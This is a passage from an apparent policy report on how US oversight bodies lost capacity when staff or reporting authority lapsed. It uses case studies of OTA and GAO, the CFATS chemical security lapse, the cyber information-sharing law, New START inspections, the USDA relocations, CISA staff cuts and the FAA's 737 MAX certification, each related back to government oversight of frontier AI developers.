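| Staff | 143 permanent employees, plus contractors | 166 in late 2024, including staff who work on audits |
| Output | About 750 publications of all kinds in some 22 years | 32 assessments, 53 short briefings and 67 audit reports in six years |
| Oversight | Congressional board with equal numbers from each party | GAO's leadership, with a council of outside advisers |
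| Who starts an assessment | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it | Congress, or often GAO itself |
| Basis | 1972 statute, still in force | Instructions in reports on spending bills |

GAO has therefore replaced OTA's headcount, but its staff have more duties than OTA's did. Audits that Congress requests or requires take priority over work that GAO starts itself, which includes many of its technology assessments. In 2024 the science team also contributed to 212 reports across GAO. About five assessments a year is modest for a team of this size, but reasonable if assessments are only part of its work.

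The Center for American Progress argues that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies all lacked the structure, autonomy and culture that made OTA successful. GAO has addressed part of this criticism. It now offers quick advice as well as long reports, and its assessments include policy options, such as the 11 in a 2023 study of regenerative medicine. But it has no counterpart to OTA's bipartisan board, so members of Congress have less control over what it studies and less reason to defend it. In *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*, the Bipartisan Policy Center judged GAO's team the closest Congress had come to reviving OTA in 24 years, but still made the case for OTA.

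The length of the gap depends on which of OTA's functions one counts. GAO published its first full assessment about seven years after OTA closed, but Congress waited 23 years for a dedicated team. OTA's founding law called for "early indications" of what new technologies would do, and GAO issued its first report on trends about ten years ahead in November 2024, roughly 29 years after the closure. In 2025 GAO concluded that it had substantially closed the gaps that the National Academy of Public Administration had found, but it was judging its own work.

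The new team depends on annual funding, as OTA did. In June 2025 Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warned that a proposed House cut would remove at least 2,200 staff, 63 percent of the workforce, and undo the effort to build scientific expertise for Congress, MeriTalk reported. The cut did not happen, but GAO's budget has been flat since 2024, and its workforce was already set to fall from 3,556 in 2025 to 3,353 in 2026 (Brown, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). On April 30, 2026, a House subcommittee approved a new cut of $200 million, about a quarter of GAO's appropriation. In a letter titled *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), the watchdog group POGO urged Congress's appropriators to reject it.

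### Was Congress worse informed afterwards?

Closing OTA plausibly left Congress worse informed, as the office's supporters often say, but it was only one of several changes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* attributes a "deep institutional gap" to the closure together with other cuts to Congress's capacity at the time. The Contract with America had also promised to cut House committee staff by a third.

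Committee staff read technical advice and turn it into questions and bills. The National Academy of Public Administration found that their number fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and by more on some committees that handle science. Hearings fell by 63 percent between the Congress of 1979–80 and that of 2015–16. OTA was open for 14 of the 34 years in the staffing comparison, so its closure cannot explain the whole decline in staff. Even if OTA had survived, committees with fewer staff would probably have used it less.

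The review therefore treated absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, as part of the problem. Harvard's Belfer Center reached a similar view in 2019, calling Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and attributing the problem to the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. If that is right, Congress still had enough information after OTA closed, but it had lost a group of people who could sort through and explain it, while committees were losing staff who did similar work.

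No study appears to have measured the closure's separate effect on what lawmakers knew or how well they legislated. Counting OTA's reports would not measure this effect, because a report may influence nobody. A researcher could use OTA's records to identify the committees that had requested its studies, then compare them with other committees that had similar staff cuts. If only the committees that had relied on OTA cited fewer technical studies after 1995, the closure would be a likely cause. This comparison would measure the use of evidence but not the quality of the laws.

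Congress's failure to revive OTA is only weak evidence that it did not need the office. Members may have valued OTA's work but objected to its cost or reputation. They may also not have noticed what they were missing, since part of OTA's job was to raise problems that Congress had not thought about.

For about seven years after the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Congress had no agency of its own producing in-depth technology assessments, and it had only occasional assessments for the next 16. The organizations that were supposed to fill the gap did not do so until Congress gave one of them money, staff and instructions.

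### How far the comparison with AI agencies goes

OTA advised Congress and had no regulatory role, so its closure did not change what any company had to report. It lost its funding and staff, though on paper it kept a legal right to information from federal agencies. BIS was no longer instructed to question AI developers, but it kept much of its legal power to do so. OTA's history is therefore evidence about losing the people who interpret information, and only indirectly about losing the information itself.

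OTA and CAISI also differ in how they gain expertise. OTA's staff relied on published research and willing experts, and the law forbade them to run laboratories. CAISI's evaluators learn mainly by testing models, including some unreleased ones. After OTA closed, lawmakers could still read its reports and consult the experts it had used. If an AI testing office closed, its tests would soon be too easy for new models, and outside experts could not test unreleased models unless developers gave them access.

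## What happened in other fields when required reporting lapsed?

Congress lost its experts when OTA closed. In three more recent cases, the legal basis for sharing information ended on a known date, while most of the people who used the information still had their jobs. The cases concern security at American chemical plants, warnings about cyberattacks, and the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia.

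### Chemical plants after July 2023

From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program required sites to report their holdings of more than 300 dangerous chemicals above set amounts. The department judged about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 registered sites to be high-risk. Those sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, accept an inspection about every two years, and check staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) ran the program.

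The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill. The program's authority expired on July 28, 2023. Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. He argued that companies had had 20 years to secure their sites and would not now tear down their fences.

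When its chemical security program lapsed, CISA immediately canceled upcoming inspections and told its inspectors that they could no longer process the program's reports or handle emails about it. Four months later, Murray (2023), who ran the agency's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that CISA no longer had an accurate national picture of where the dangerous chemicals were. Murray put the loss at about 160 inspections and 9,000 watchlist checks a month.

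In 2023 the agency estimated that 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of a high-risk site. A year after the lapse, Murray's *State of Chemical Security* (2024) replaced that figure with the words "We Do Not Know". GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) gives the department's estimate "as of 2025" as more than 89 million people, which suggests that officials are still repeating a count from before the lapse. A government that stops collecting information may keep using its last figures without saying how old they are.

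### How good were the official estimates of risk?

Murray also estimated the harm in the 2024 slides. CISA had missed about 1,650 inspections in a year, and 35 percent of past inspections had found at least one problem that a site had to fix. Multiplying the two gives about 577 sites that might have an undiscovered security gap, or more than one in six of all the sites the program had covered.

The number of missed inspections is credible, since 3,200 sites on a two-year cycle would need 1,600 inspections a year. The number of gaps is a projection, which could be too low if some sites relaxed their security once nobody was checking, or too high if others found and fixed their own problems. Both seem to have happened. Murray listed cuts to security staff and late incident reports among the effects on industry, without giving numbers. He also told 3E's *Amid Security Concerns, Chemical Industry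 and Government Unite for CFATS Reinstatement* that some companies were still following the program's practices voluntarily.

Murray also claimed in 2023 that, had the program continued, CISA would probably have caught someone with suspected terrorist ties in the first four months after it lapsed. The department's figures roughly support this. It says it vetted about 500,000 people over the life of the program and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. Facilities hired or admitted an estimated 36,000 unvetted people in those four months, so the expected number of matches was a little under one, and the chance of at least one was about 60 percent. However, being on the watchlist doesn't mean that a person would have carried out an attack.

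Murray used these estimates to argue that Congress should renew the program, and no better evidence has followed. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had never assessed how ending the program affected security. Paul may therefore have been right that most plants stayed about as safe as before. But he was wrong that nobody would notice, since CISA officials and every company and association GAO interviewed named the loss of watchlist checks as the biggest problem since the lapse.

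### The inspectors stayed, then left

The inspectors, who numbered roughly 100 in July 2023 according to the union, kept their jobs after they lost their powers. Congress had left money in place for employees to work on other chemical security projects, and CISA moved the inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary program that offers chemical sites free security advice. They kept visiting sites, including small ones that the mandatory program had not covered, and presumably kept most of their skills.

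The program began to lose its funding first. Coyle (2024), in *Reader Comment*, described a conversation with a CISA employee who said the agency was gradually moving the program's funds to other programs. Coyle quoted no documents. A blogger who has campaigned for the inspectors for years, Coyle is a partisan but well-connected source.

According to GAO, CISA had 214 people working on chemical security at the end of September 2024, 14 months after the lapse, and had filled 96 percent of the positions. A year later it had 52 people and had filled 25 percent. These figures include some staff who never worked on the old program and leave out people on paid leave who were about to depart.

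It is hard to blame the lapse alone, because the staff left during the Trump administration's general reduction of the federal workforce, which affected the whole agency. But the lapse helped determine which staff the administration considered expendable. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) found that the administration's budget documents cited "the sunsetting of the CFATS program" to justify phasing out the inspectors. That part of the request covered 224 positions and $40 million. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the fiscal 2027 request again proposed removing the program's positions, 223 by then, and again cited the lapsed authority.

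In April 2025 CISA told the inspectors that it no longer required them. About 80 were left, by Coyle's count in *Chemical Security Inspector Reduction in Force*. If that figure and the union's are both about right, the agency lost around a fifth of its inspectors in the year of the lapse and the year after. A budget decision then put all the rest at risk at once. The program's expertise had looked nearly intact for more than a year, whereas economists measure a steady monthly decay in shipyards. But the program had already lost the legal duty that would have made it awkward to cut.

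According to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSI RIF* (2025), those people had learned over more than 15 years, mostly in the field, which security measures worked at refineries, research laboratories, small warehouses and farm supply stores. An evaluator gains the same kind of tacit knowledge by testing many models.

### Records and relationships

The program's old records also lost much of their value to outsiders within about three years of the lapse, even though no one is known to have deleted them. GAO wanted to analyze the data on inspections and violations, but found that CISA no longer kept them in a form that GAO could readily review. GAO judged the data too unreliable to use because nobody was maintaining them in a way that protected their quality. Yet CISA had used the same data for a draft assessment of risks to the chemical sector, which it finished in February 2025. That draft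 has been on hold during a policy review, and the last completed assessment dates from 2015.

Companies also lost their contacts at CISA. Representatives told GAO that they had been able to discuss weaknesses candidly with officials they knew, without fear of punishment. After the staff cuts, many no longer knew whom to call. One company recalled a fire that spread from an illegal campfire to its perimeter fence. Its CISA contact brought together the police, the fire department, a hazardous materials team, social services and the railroad that owned the land next door. The company said that without that contact it would not have known whom to ask. GAO spoke to only six companies and three associations and warns that their views may not be typical, but they had little reason to exaggerate how much they valued their regulator.

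The complaints GAO recorded are about the 2025 staff cuts, not the 2023 lapse. For the two years in between, companies could still call the same inspectors, who no longer had the power to inspect them.

After the mandatory program lapsed, only ChemLock was left to take its place, and Murray said from the start that it was "in no way a replacement". ChemLock has since shrunk, and CISA has stopped most of its on-site assessments. In 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have their staff checked against the watchlist. The old checks had cost about $500,000 a year. The department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

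Congress has not restored the program. Murray expected backlogs of inspections, reports, security plans and watchlist checks if it did. At the old rate of 160 inspections a month, visiting each of 3,200 high-risk sites once would take 20 months. About a quarter of the staff remain, and if output fell in proportion, the visits would take more than six years. CISA would also have to work out again which sites were high-risk. Former staff could do this fastest, but they may not come back. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment CFATS Should Return* (2025) suggests that most had left the government and would be reluctant to return because of how it had treated its employees that year.

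### The cyber law that compelled nobody

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called "the cyber law" below, because the agency CISA has the same initials) left companies to decide whether to share information with the government. A company that finds a hacker in its network may want to warn others by sharing, for example, the address the attack came from or a sample of the malicious code. Its lawyers may advise against it, because a warning could lead to a lawsuit, become public through a freedom of information request, or make the company lose the right to keep related legal advice confidential. The cyber law reduced those risks for companies that shared information under its rules.

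When a legal protection for voluntary sharing ends, as the cyber law's did, companies may stop sharing information because it has become riskier, even though their reasons for sharing haven't changed. This differs from the end of a reporting duty, after which companies may stop because they no longer have to share. The cyber law's lapse is therefore a test of how well voluntary sharing survives legal uncertainty.

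The law's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, just before a federal government shutdown. The bill that reopened the government on November 12 restored the law through January 30, 2026, after which it lapsed for another four days. The spending act of February 3 revived it until September 30, 2026, and made the renewal retroactive (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A further stopgap extended it to December 11, so it was still in force on December 5, 2026.

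Reported effects on sharing were small. Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* reported that Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, through which health companies exchange warnings, said the first lapse had almost no effect on its members, whose sharing had grown steadily for years. Computer Weekly also wrote that the impact on data sharing appeared to have been limited.

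That evidence is thin, and Weiss was talking only about companies warning one another. There seems to be no published count of what they sent to the government before, during and after the lapse. Even a count would be hard to interpret. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that the shutdown had sent home about 35 percent of CISA's workforce at the time, so fewer people were there to receive warnings or reply to them. The gap also lasted only six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal, so their lawyers might have tolerated a risk they would not have accepted for years.

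The harm from short renewals may take longer to appear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observed that the string of extensions and lapses makes it difficult for companies to plan long-term information sharing. Companies that already share information will probably continue, but those considering a new arrangement may wait. That loss would not show up in the figures of an existing group like Health-ISAC.

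Nothing suggests that the lapse itself eroded officials' skills. CISA did lose staff that autumn, but for reasons unrelated to the cyber law.

Industry groups want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) identifies Senator Paul as the obstacle. He now chairs the responsible Senate committee and insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech. Paul has held up both the chemical program and the cyber law, which suggests that it takes little opposition to end an arrangement with an expiry date.

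### Nuclear inspections and data under New START

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged detailed data on their forces every six months and notified each other when, for example, a missile moved to another base. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. On some of these, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads.

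New START's inspections, data exchanges and limits ended at different times. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The data exchanges continued until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States withheld its own data in response. By 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The treaty and its limits expired on February 5, 2026.

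Satellite images can show missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carries, so New START's inspections mattered most for warhead counts. By the end of 2022, the State Department still had Russia's twice-yearly declarations but had gone almost three years without an inspection. In January 2023, before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2022. It did not think Russia had exceeded the limit significantly.

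This loss of confidence was observed while the required reports were still arriving. Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, so even a small uncertainty prevented a firm answer. Had Russia declared 1,300, the same lack of inspections might not have changed the verdict.

When the data exchange ended, uncertainty spread to things the declarations had covered, such as which missiles were at which base. Outside analysts were affected too, because the governments had published totals from the exchange. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that estimates the size of the world's nuclear arsenals, could no longer compare its own figures with those totals. A gradually worsening estimate is hard to spot from outside without the official figures that would reveal the error.

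The public evidence about inspectors' skills is much weaker. American inspectors came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, and last inspected a Russian base under the treaty in early 2020. An officer could have joined the agency that summer and served more than five years without ever making such a visit. Inspectors lost another source of practice in November 2020, when the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over Russia. Benkard's rate for aircraft workers, 4 percent a month, would leave less than 6 percent of the original know-how after 71 months. That is surely too pessimistic for inspectors who kept training. No public test of their skills exists, so the erosion of those skills is a reasonable but unconfirmed prediction.

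Intelligence agencies still watch Russia's forces, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Neither replaces inspectors counting warheads at a base. Inspections never resumed, and the New START treaty expired without a successor.

### The lapses compared

| | Chemical plant program | Cyber law | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal arrangement | Companies had to report holdings and accept inspections | Companies that chose to share warnings had legal protection | Each government had to exchange data and accept inspections |
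| End | July 28, 2023 | September 30, 2025, and again briefly in early 2026 | Inspections March 2020; data February 2023; treaty February 5, 2026 |
| Observed | Inspections fell to zero; chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between 2024 and 2025; old data became unusable for auditors | Little reported change in sharing | State Department could not confirm warhead numbers for 2022 |
| Only predicted or estimated | 577 sites with undiscovered gaps; long backlogs on restart | Less sharing if uncertainty continues | Erosion of inspectors' skills |
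| Replacement | Voluntary advice, since reduced | None needed after renewal | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Restored? | No | Yes, until December 11, 2026 | Not before the treaty expired |

Of the three cases, only the chemical program had a large, documented loss of government experts, and the lapse was one of several causes. The other two cases concern information rather than expertise, and the harm differed partly because the lapses differed in length. Six weeks without the cyber law had little reported effect, while almost three years without nuclear inspections weakened an official judgment.

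### How closely AI resembles these cases

Frontier AI changes much faster than chemical plants or missile forces do. The fences and storage tanks that chemical plants had in 2023 are mostly still there, which was the sensible part of Paul's argument, and CISA could keep citing a 2015 risk assessment. Chemical inspectors could keep their skills current through ChemLock because the plants they visited were much like the ones they had regulated. An AI evaluator who lost access to new models would be out of date within months. In this respect, the older cases probably understate how much a lapse would harm an AI agency.

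Having so few companies to track would make a lapse in AI reporting less damaging in one respect. When the chemical program ended, CISA lost track of which of tens of thousands of sites held dangerous chemicals. Only a few companies train frontier models, and officials could identify most of them from news coverage, so they would still know whom to ask even as they lost the details of training runs and security. But with so few companies, each refusal matters more. New START had two parties, and the exchange of data ended once one of them withdrew. If one of the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI pulled out, the center might lose its source of information about the most capable model in the country.

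The nuclear case is the closest match for models that companies use only internally, because both weapons and models are kept secret. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, as they can a missile silo, and electricity contracts can too, but neither shows what the model inside can do. A developer's written summary is like a country's declared warhead count, and officials who can't check it themselves may come to trust it less even if it arrives on time. The comparison no longer holds once a company releases the model, because anyone can then test it, at least with its safeguards on.

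The experience with the cyber law is mildly encouraging for voluntary testing agreements. Companies kept sharing warnings through a gap in legal protection, presumably because they get warnings back. A developer that gives CAISI access to a model also benefits, because the center may find flaws that the developer missed. It gains much less from reporting a near miss in its own laboratory to the government, which could embarrass it and help its rivals. The case therefore gives some reason to expect developers to keep providing access to models without a legal duty, but hardly any reason to expect them to keep reporting incidents.

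The chemical inspectors kept their jobs for more than a year after the law lapsed, until officials writing a budget pointed out that the law no longer required their work. This risk does not depend on the technology, so any BIS staff whose job was to collect AI companies' reports under the 2023 executive order would have faced it after January 2025. CAISI was safer because it tested models itself and had no reporting duty whose end could be used to justify cutting it.

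## What happens when an agency loses its experts but keeps its powers?

The chemical inspectors lost their legal authority in 2023 and most of their jobs two years later, so their case mixes two kinds of loss. Two agricultural research agencies in 2019 and the cyber agency CISA in 2025 lost experts but kept their legal powers and sources of information. The problem developed more slowly at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because much of the expertise it relied on belonged to the company it regulated.

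### Two research agencies move to Kansas City

In June 2019 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would move most of the staff of two of its agencies from Washington to the Kansas City region. The Economic Research Service, which mainly employs economists, studies farm markets, food and the rural economy. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards about $2 billion a year in grants for research and education. Employees had about four months to decide whether to move or leave.

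The move changed neither agency's purpose nor its legal powers, and universities kept submitting grant proposals, so it comes close to a natural experiment in what happens when agencies lose people but not information. The main complication is the pandemic, which began about six months after the move took effect on September 30, 2019.

According to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022), an estimated 121 permanent employees left the research service in fiscal year 2019, or 44 percent of the staff it had a year earlier. An estimated 157 left the grants agency, or 55 percent. By July 2020 each agency had about 150 people, down from more than 300 in 2016. The department's economic analysis of the move had assumed that nobody would leave.

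The research service published half as many journal articles and research reports in fiscal 2020 as in fiscal 2018, according to GAO findings reported by Government Executive (2023). Its output of outlook reports, which forecast crop and livestock markets, held steady. Officials told GAO that they had put these reports first because a statute requires them. An outlook report takes about four weeks to prepare, while a research report can take two years. After losing half its experts, the service kept up the work required by law and cut back on slower research that might have produced new findings.

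At the grants agency, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. The delay was modest for an agency that had lost half its staff, perhaps because panels of outside scientists review the proposals. Work that depended on a few of the agency's own employees suffered more. Seven of its eight budget staff left in fiscal 2019, and the following spring its payments to state universities went out about two months late. Officials also told GAO that too few managers remained to make hiring decisions, which slowed the replacement of staff who had left.

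Headcount recovered in two to three years, but experience did not.

| | End of fiscal 2018 | July 2020 | End of fiscal 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research service, permanent staff | 273 | About 150 | 246 | 285 |
| Grants agency, permanent staff | 288 | About 150 | 246 | 323 |
| Research service, share with two years' service or less | 16% | – | 66% | – |
| Grants agency, share with two years' service or less | 18% | – | 79% | – |

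GAO concluded that productivity had largely recovered by the end of fiscal 2021, based on the number of reports the research service issued and the days the grants agency took to process a grant. Neither measures the quality of the work. The grants agency, staffed mostly by newcomers, processed the next year's proposals faster than in any of the previous five years. The newcomers may have found better procedures or asked applicants fewer questions, and GAO's data do not show which.

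Katherine Smith Evans, who once ran the research service, was much more pessimistic. In KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered*, published in February 2021, near the low point, she said the agencies had been "decimated" and could no longer do the work they existed to do. Staff and output later rose, so the damage to them was not permanent. Evans may still have been right about the loss of judgment, which takes longer to replace than an economist's post takes to fill.

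The recovery also depended partly on undoing the policy that caused the losses. Between August 2021 and May 2022 the grants agency hired 71 people who could work from home permanently, wherever they lived, and officials said this widened the pool of candidates. An agency could not use remote hiring to replace staff who must work in a secure room, as CAISI's evaluators sometimes must.

The department has since begun a larger reorganization, in which it plans to move thousands more jobs out of the capital. GAO's *Department of Agriculture*, published in November 2026, found that the department's workforce fell by 20 percent between December 2024 and March 2026. The grants agency, which had spent three years rebuilding, lost 41 percent, more than any other agency in the department. The department gave GAO no documents showing that it had analyzed the likely effects. *USDA hasn’t looked at staff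 attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reported that the department's internal data nonetheless pointed to heavy turnover.

### Cuts at the cyber agency

CISA, which defends civilian federal networks and helps companies protect power grids, hospitals and water systems, had about 3,400 employees before President Trump's second term. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that it had about 2,200 and that 2,800 would be ideal, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026). The agency had lost about 35 percent of its staff in about 17 months, more than the administration had planned. A 2025 budget supplement had projected 2,324 employees for fiscal 2026 (Defense One, 2025).

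Many of the departures were formally voluntary. Axios reported that about 774 people took a buyout in 2025. Buyouts appeal most to people who are ready to retire or have good offers elsewhere, and both groups tend to know a great deal. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by late May, departures were about to leave five of CISA's six operational divisions and six of its ten regional offices without senior leaders.

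CISA kept its main legal powers. It can still order civilian federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws in their systems, and it issued three such emergency directives in 2025. The losses fell on services that depended on skilled people:

- Members of its red team, who break into networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, were among the probationary employees it dismissed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*.
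- Layoffs in October 2025 hit the division that manages relations with companies and local governments.
- A program that warned organizations of coming ransomware attacks lost the only employee who sent the warnings.

The administration's proposed fiscal 2027 budget would go further. Cybersecurity Dive found that it would end CISA's work on election security, reduce its network of field advisers and cut training for infrastructure operators. The proposal would eliminate 867 positions but leave 2,865, more than CISA now fills. It therefore leaves room for the hiring Mullin wants, because many of the positions it would eliminate are already empty.

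CISA's acting director at the time gave conflicting accounts of whether the agency had enough staff. In January 2026, Gottumukkala (2026), in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, told a House committee that the agency needed a workforce that was "more capable and technically skilled", not larger, and, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, that "we have the staff that we need". Eleven weeks earlier, Gottumukkala had written in a memo that a vacancy rate of about 40 percent across key mission areas "hampered" the agency. Representative Bennie Thompson (2026) quoted the memo in *Amendment to H. Res. 1128*. Thompson is a Democrat who opposes the cuts, but the words are Gottumukkala's, and an internal memo is usually franker than testimony.

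The dismissal of red team members, the vacancies in key areas and the decision to hire again suggest that the people CISA lost were not mostly those it could spare. CISA therefore does not seem to have become more capable by shrinking, though a smaller agency with better engineers could in principle do more than a larger one with weaker engineers. In March 2026 the new acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to recruit more than 300 people. Six months later, about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA wanted them to rebuild its core teams. If all of them start, they will replace about one in five of the people it has lost.

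It is harder to say how much the cuts weakened the country's cyber defenses. CyberScoop reported in February 2026, relying largely on anonymous sources, that the loss of people and programs had significantly diminished CISA's capabilities. In an August letter, the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) asked GAO to investigate and conceded that "little is known" about the effect on CISA's services. GAO could count the research service's published reports, but much of CISA's work is preventing attacks, which is harder to measure.

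The cuts also affect the government's work on frontier AI. Under the June 2026 executive order, CISA helps develop the classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Red team members who know how real intrusions unfold could tell whether a model's success on a test would matter against a defended network, but CISA dismissed some of them before it took on this work.

### One employee and 4,300 warnings

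CISA's ransomware warning program shows how an agency can lose information when it loses a person. Ransomware attackers usually enter a network some time before they lock its files and demand payment. From late 2022, CISA collected tips about these break-ins from security researchers, internet companies and intelligence agencies, and warned the victims while they could still act. It sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024.

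One employee, David Stern, sent all of them. In the fall of 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a job in Boston with the federal disaster agency or quit, and he resigned on December 19, according to Cybersecurity Dive. People familiar with the program said it depended on tips from researchers who trusted him personally, and that these relationships would not transfer to a successor. One said private groups that supplied information were reconsidering how to work with CISA. CISA said the program "has not stopped" and was reportedly preparing several people to take over.

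No law required the researchers to send tips, and no law changed when Stern left. If fewer tips now arrive, the loss of staff alone will have caused the drop. Stern said in August 2025 that the total number of warnings had reached 4,300, so CISA sent at most 1,000 in the first seven months or so of 2025, compared with about 1,200 in an average seven months of 2024. The pace may have slowed even before he resigned, although the number of attacks also varies. A published count for 2026 would show whether the program survived his departure.

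CISA estimates that the warnings saved victims more than $9 billion, or about $2 million each. The agency benefits from a high estimate, but even a tenth of those savings would have justified paying a second person to learn Stern's job.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

An agency can keep its staff and still fall behind if the people who best understand a technology work for the firm that makes it. The FAA must certify that a new airliner is safe before airlines may fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so under a system called Organization Designation Authorization it lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. These engineers apply the FAA's rules, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA can keep any decision for itself, but it tends to delegate more as it gains confidence in a company. Certification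 plans set out how a company will show that each part of an aircraft meets the rules, and by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

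The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing aircraft model, and poor communication made the problem worse. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the inspector general also found continuing weaknesses that year, including limited engineering resources.

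The House inquiry blamed Boeing's conduct more. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, it concluded that the company had played down the fact that MCAS was a new system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction in about four seconds, although its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, Boeing did not tell the FAA about the slower times because the agency did not require it to. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems.

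The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) credits the House report to the Democratic majority's staff. But the report's account of what the FAA did not know agrees with the inspector general's, which carries more weight because that office does not answer to either party in Congress.

The FAA had the legal power to keep the MCAS approval for itself, demand the simulator results and refuse to certify the aircraft. But its engineers could use those powers only if they suspected that a modest software change deserved attention, and they depended on Boeing to tell them. The FAA also had too few engineers, but hiring more would not have fully solved the problem, because the House inquiry found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request (Axios, *House report says errors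 at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020).

Delegating certification work to manufacturers is defensible while the agency can still tell when to check that work. Defenders of delegation point out that a company's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and that the system certified generations of safe airliners. Stephen Dickson, then the FAA's head, rejected the idea that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. A later audit of Boeing's production lines found that the FAA's own processes limited its ability to identify and resolve problems there, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

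Oversight of frontier AI relies on the developer even more heavily than aviation oversight relies on the manufacturer. Boeing's appointed engineers had a formal duty to the FAA, while an AI company's red team answers only to the company. A government evaluator reading a developer's summary is in roughly the same position as an FAA engineer reading about MCAS, and needs enough skill to notice when a dull paragraph describes something new.

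### Pay and the revolving door

Government agencies recruit from the same pool of people as the companies they oversee but pay less. Axios noted that federal agencies struggle to hire cyber specialists for this reason, and the pay gap in AI is much wider. In 2026 the maximum salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, was $197,200 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, on top of salaries. Individual awards vary widely and stock can lose value, but a federal office cannot come close to matching that average.

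The agricultural economists described above left because they were ordered to move, and the cyber staff left through dismissals, buyouts and forced transfers. Low pay did not cause these losses, but it matters more afterwards, when the agency tries to hire people who no longer expect the job security that used to make up for a lower salary.

The movement of staff between agencies and industry, known as the revolving door, is a separate worry because officials who hope to join a company might treat it gently. But they might instead enforce the rules with great skill to show an employer what they can do. Researchers have found evidence for both.

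*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients in such cases had generally been tougher than the others, by measures such as the share of investors' losses they recovered. The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

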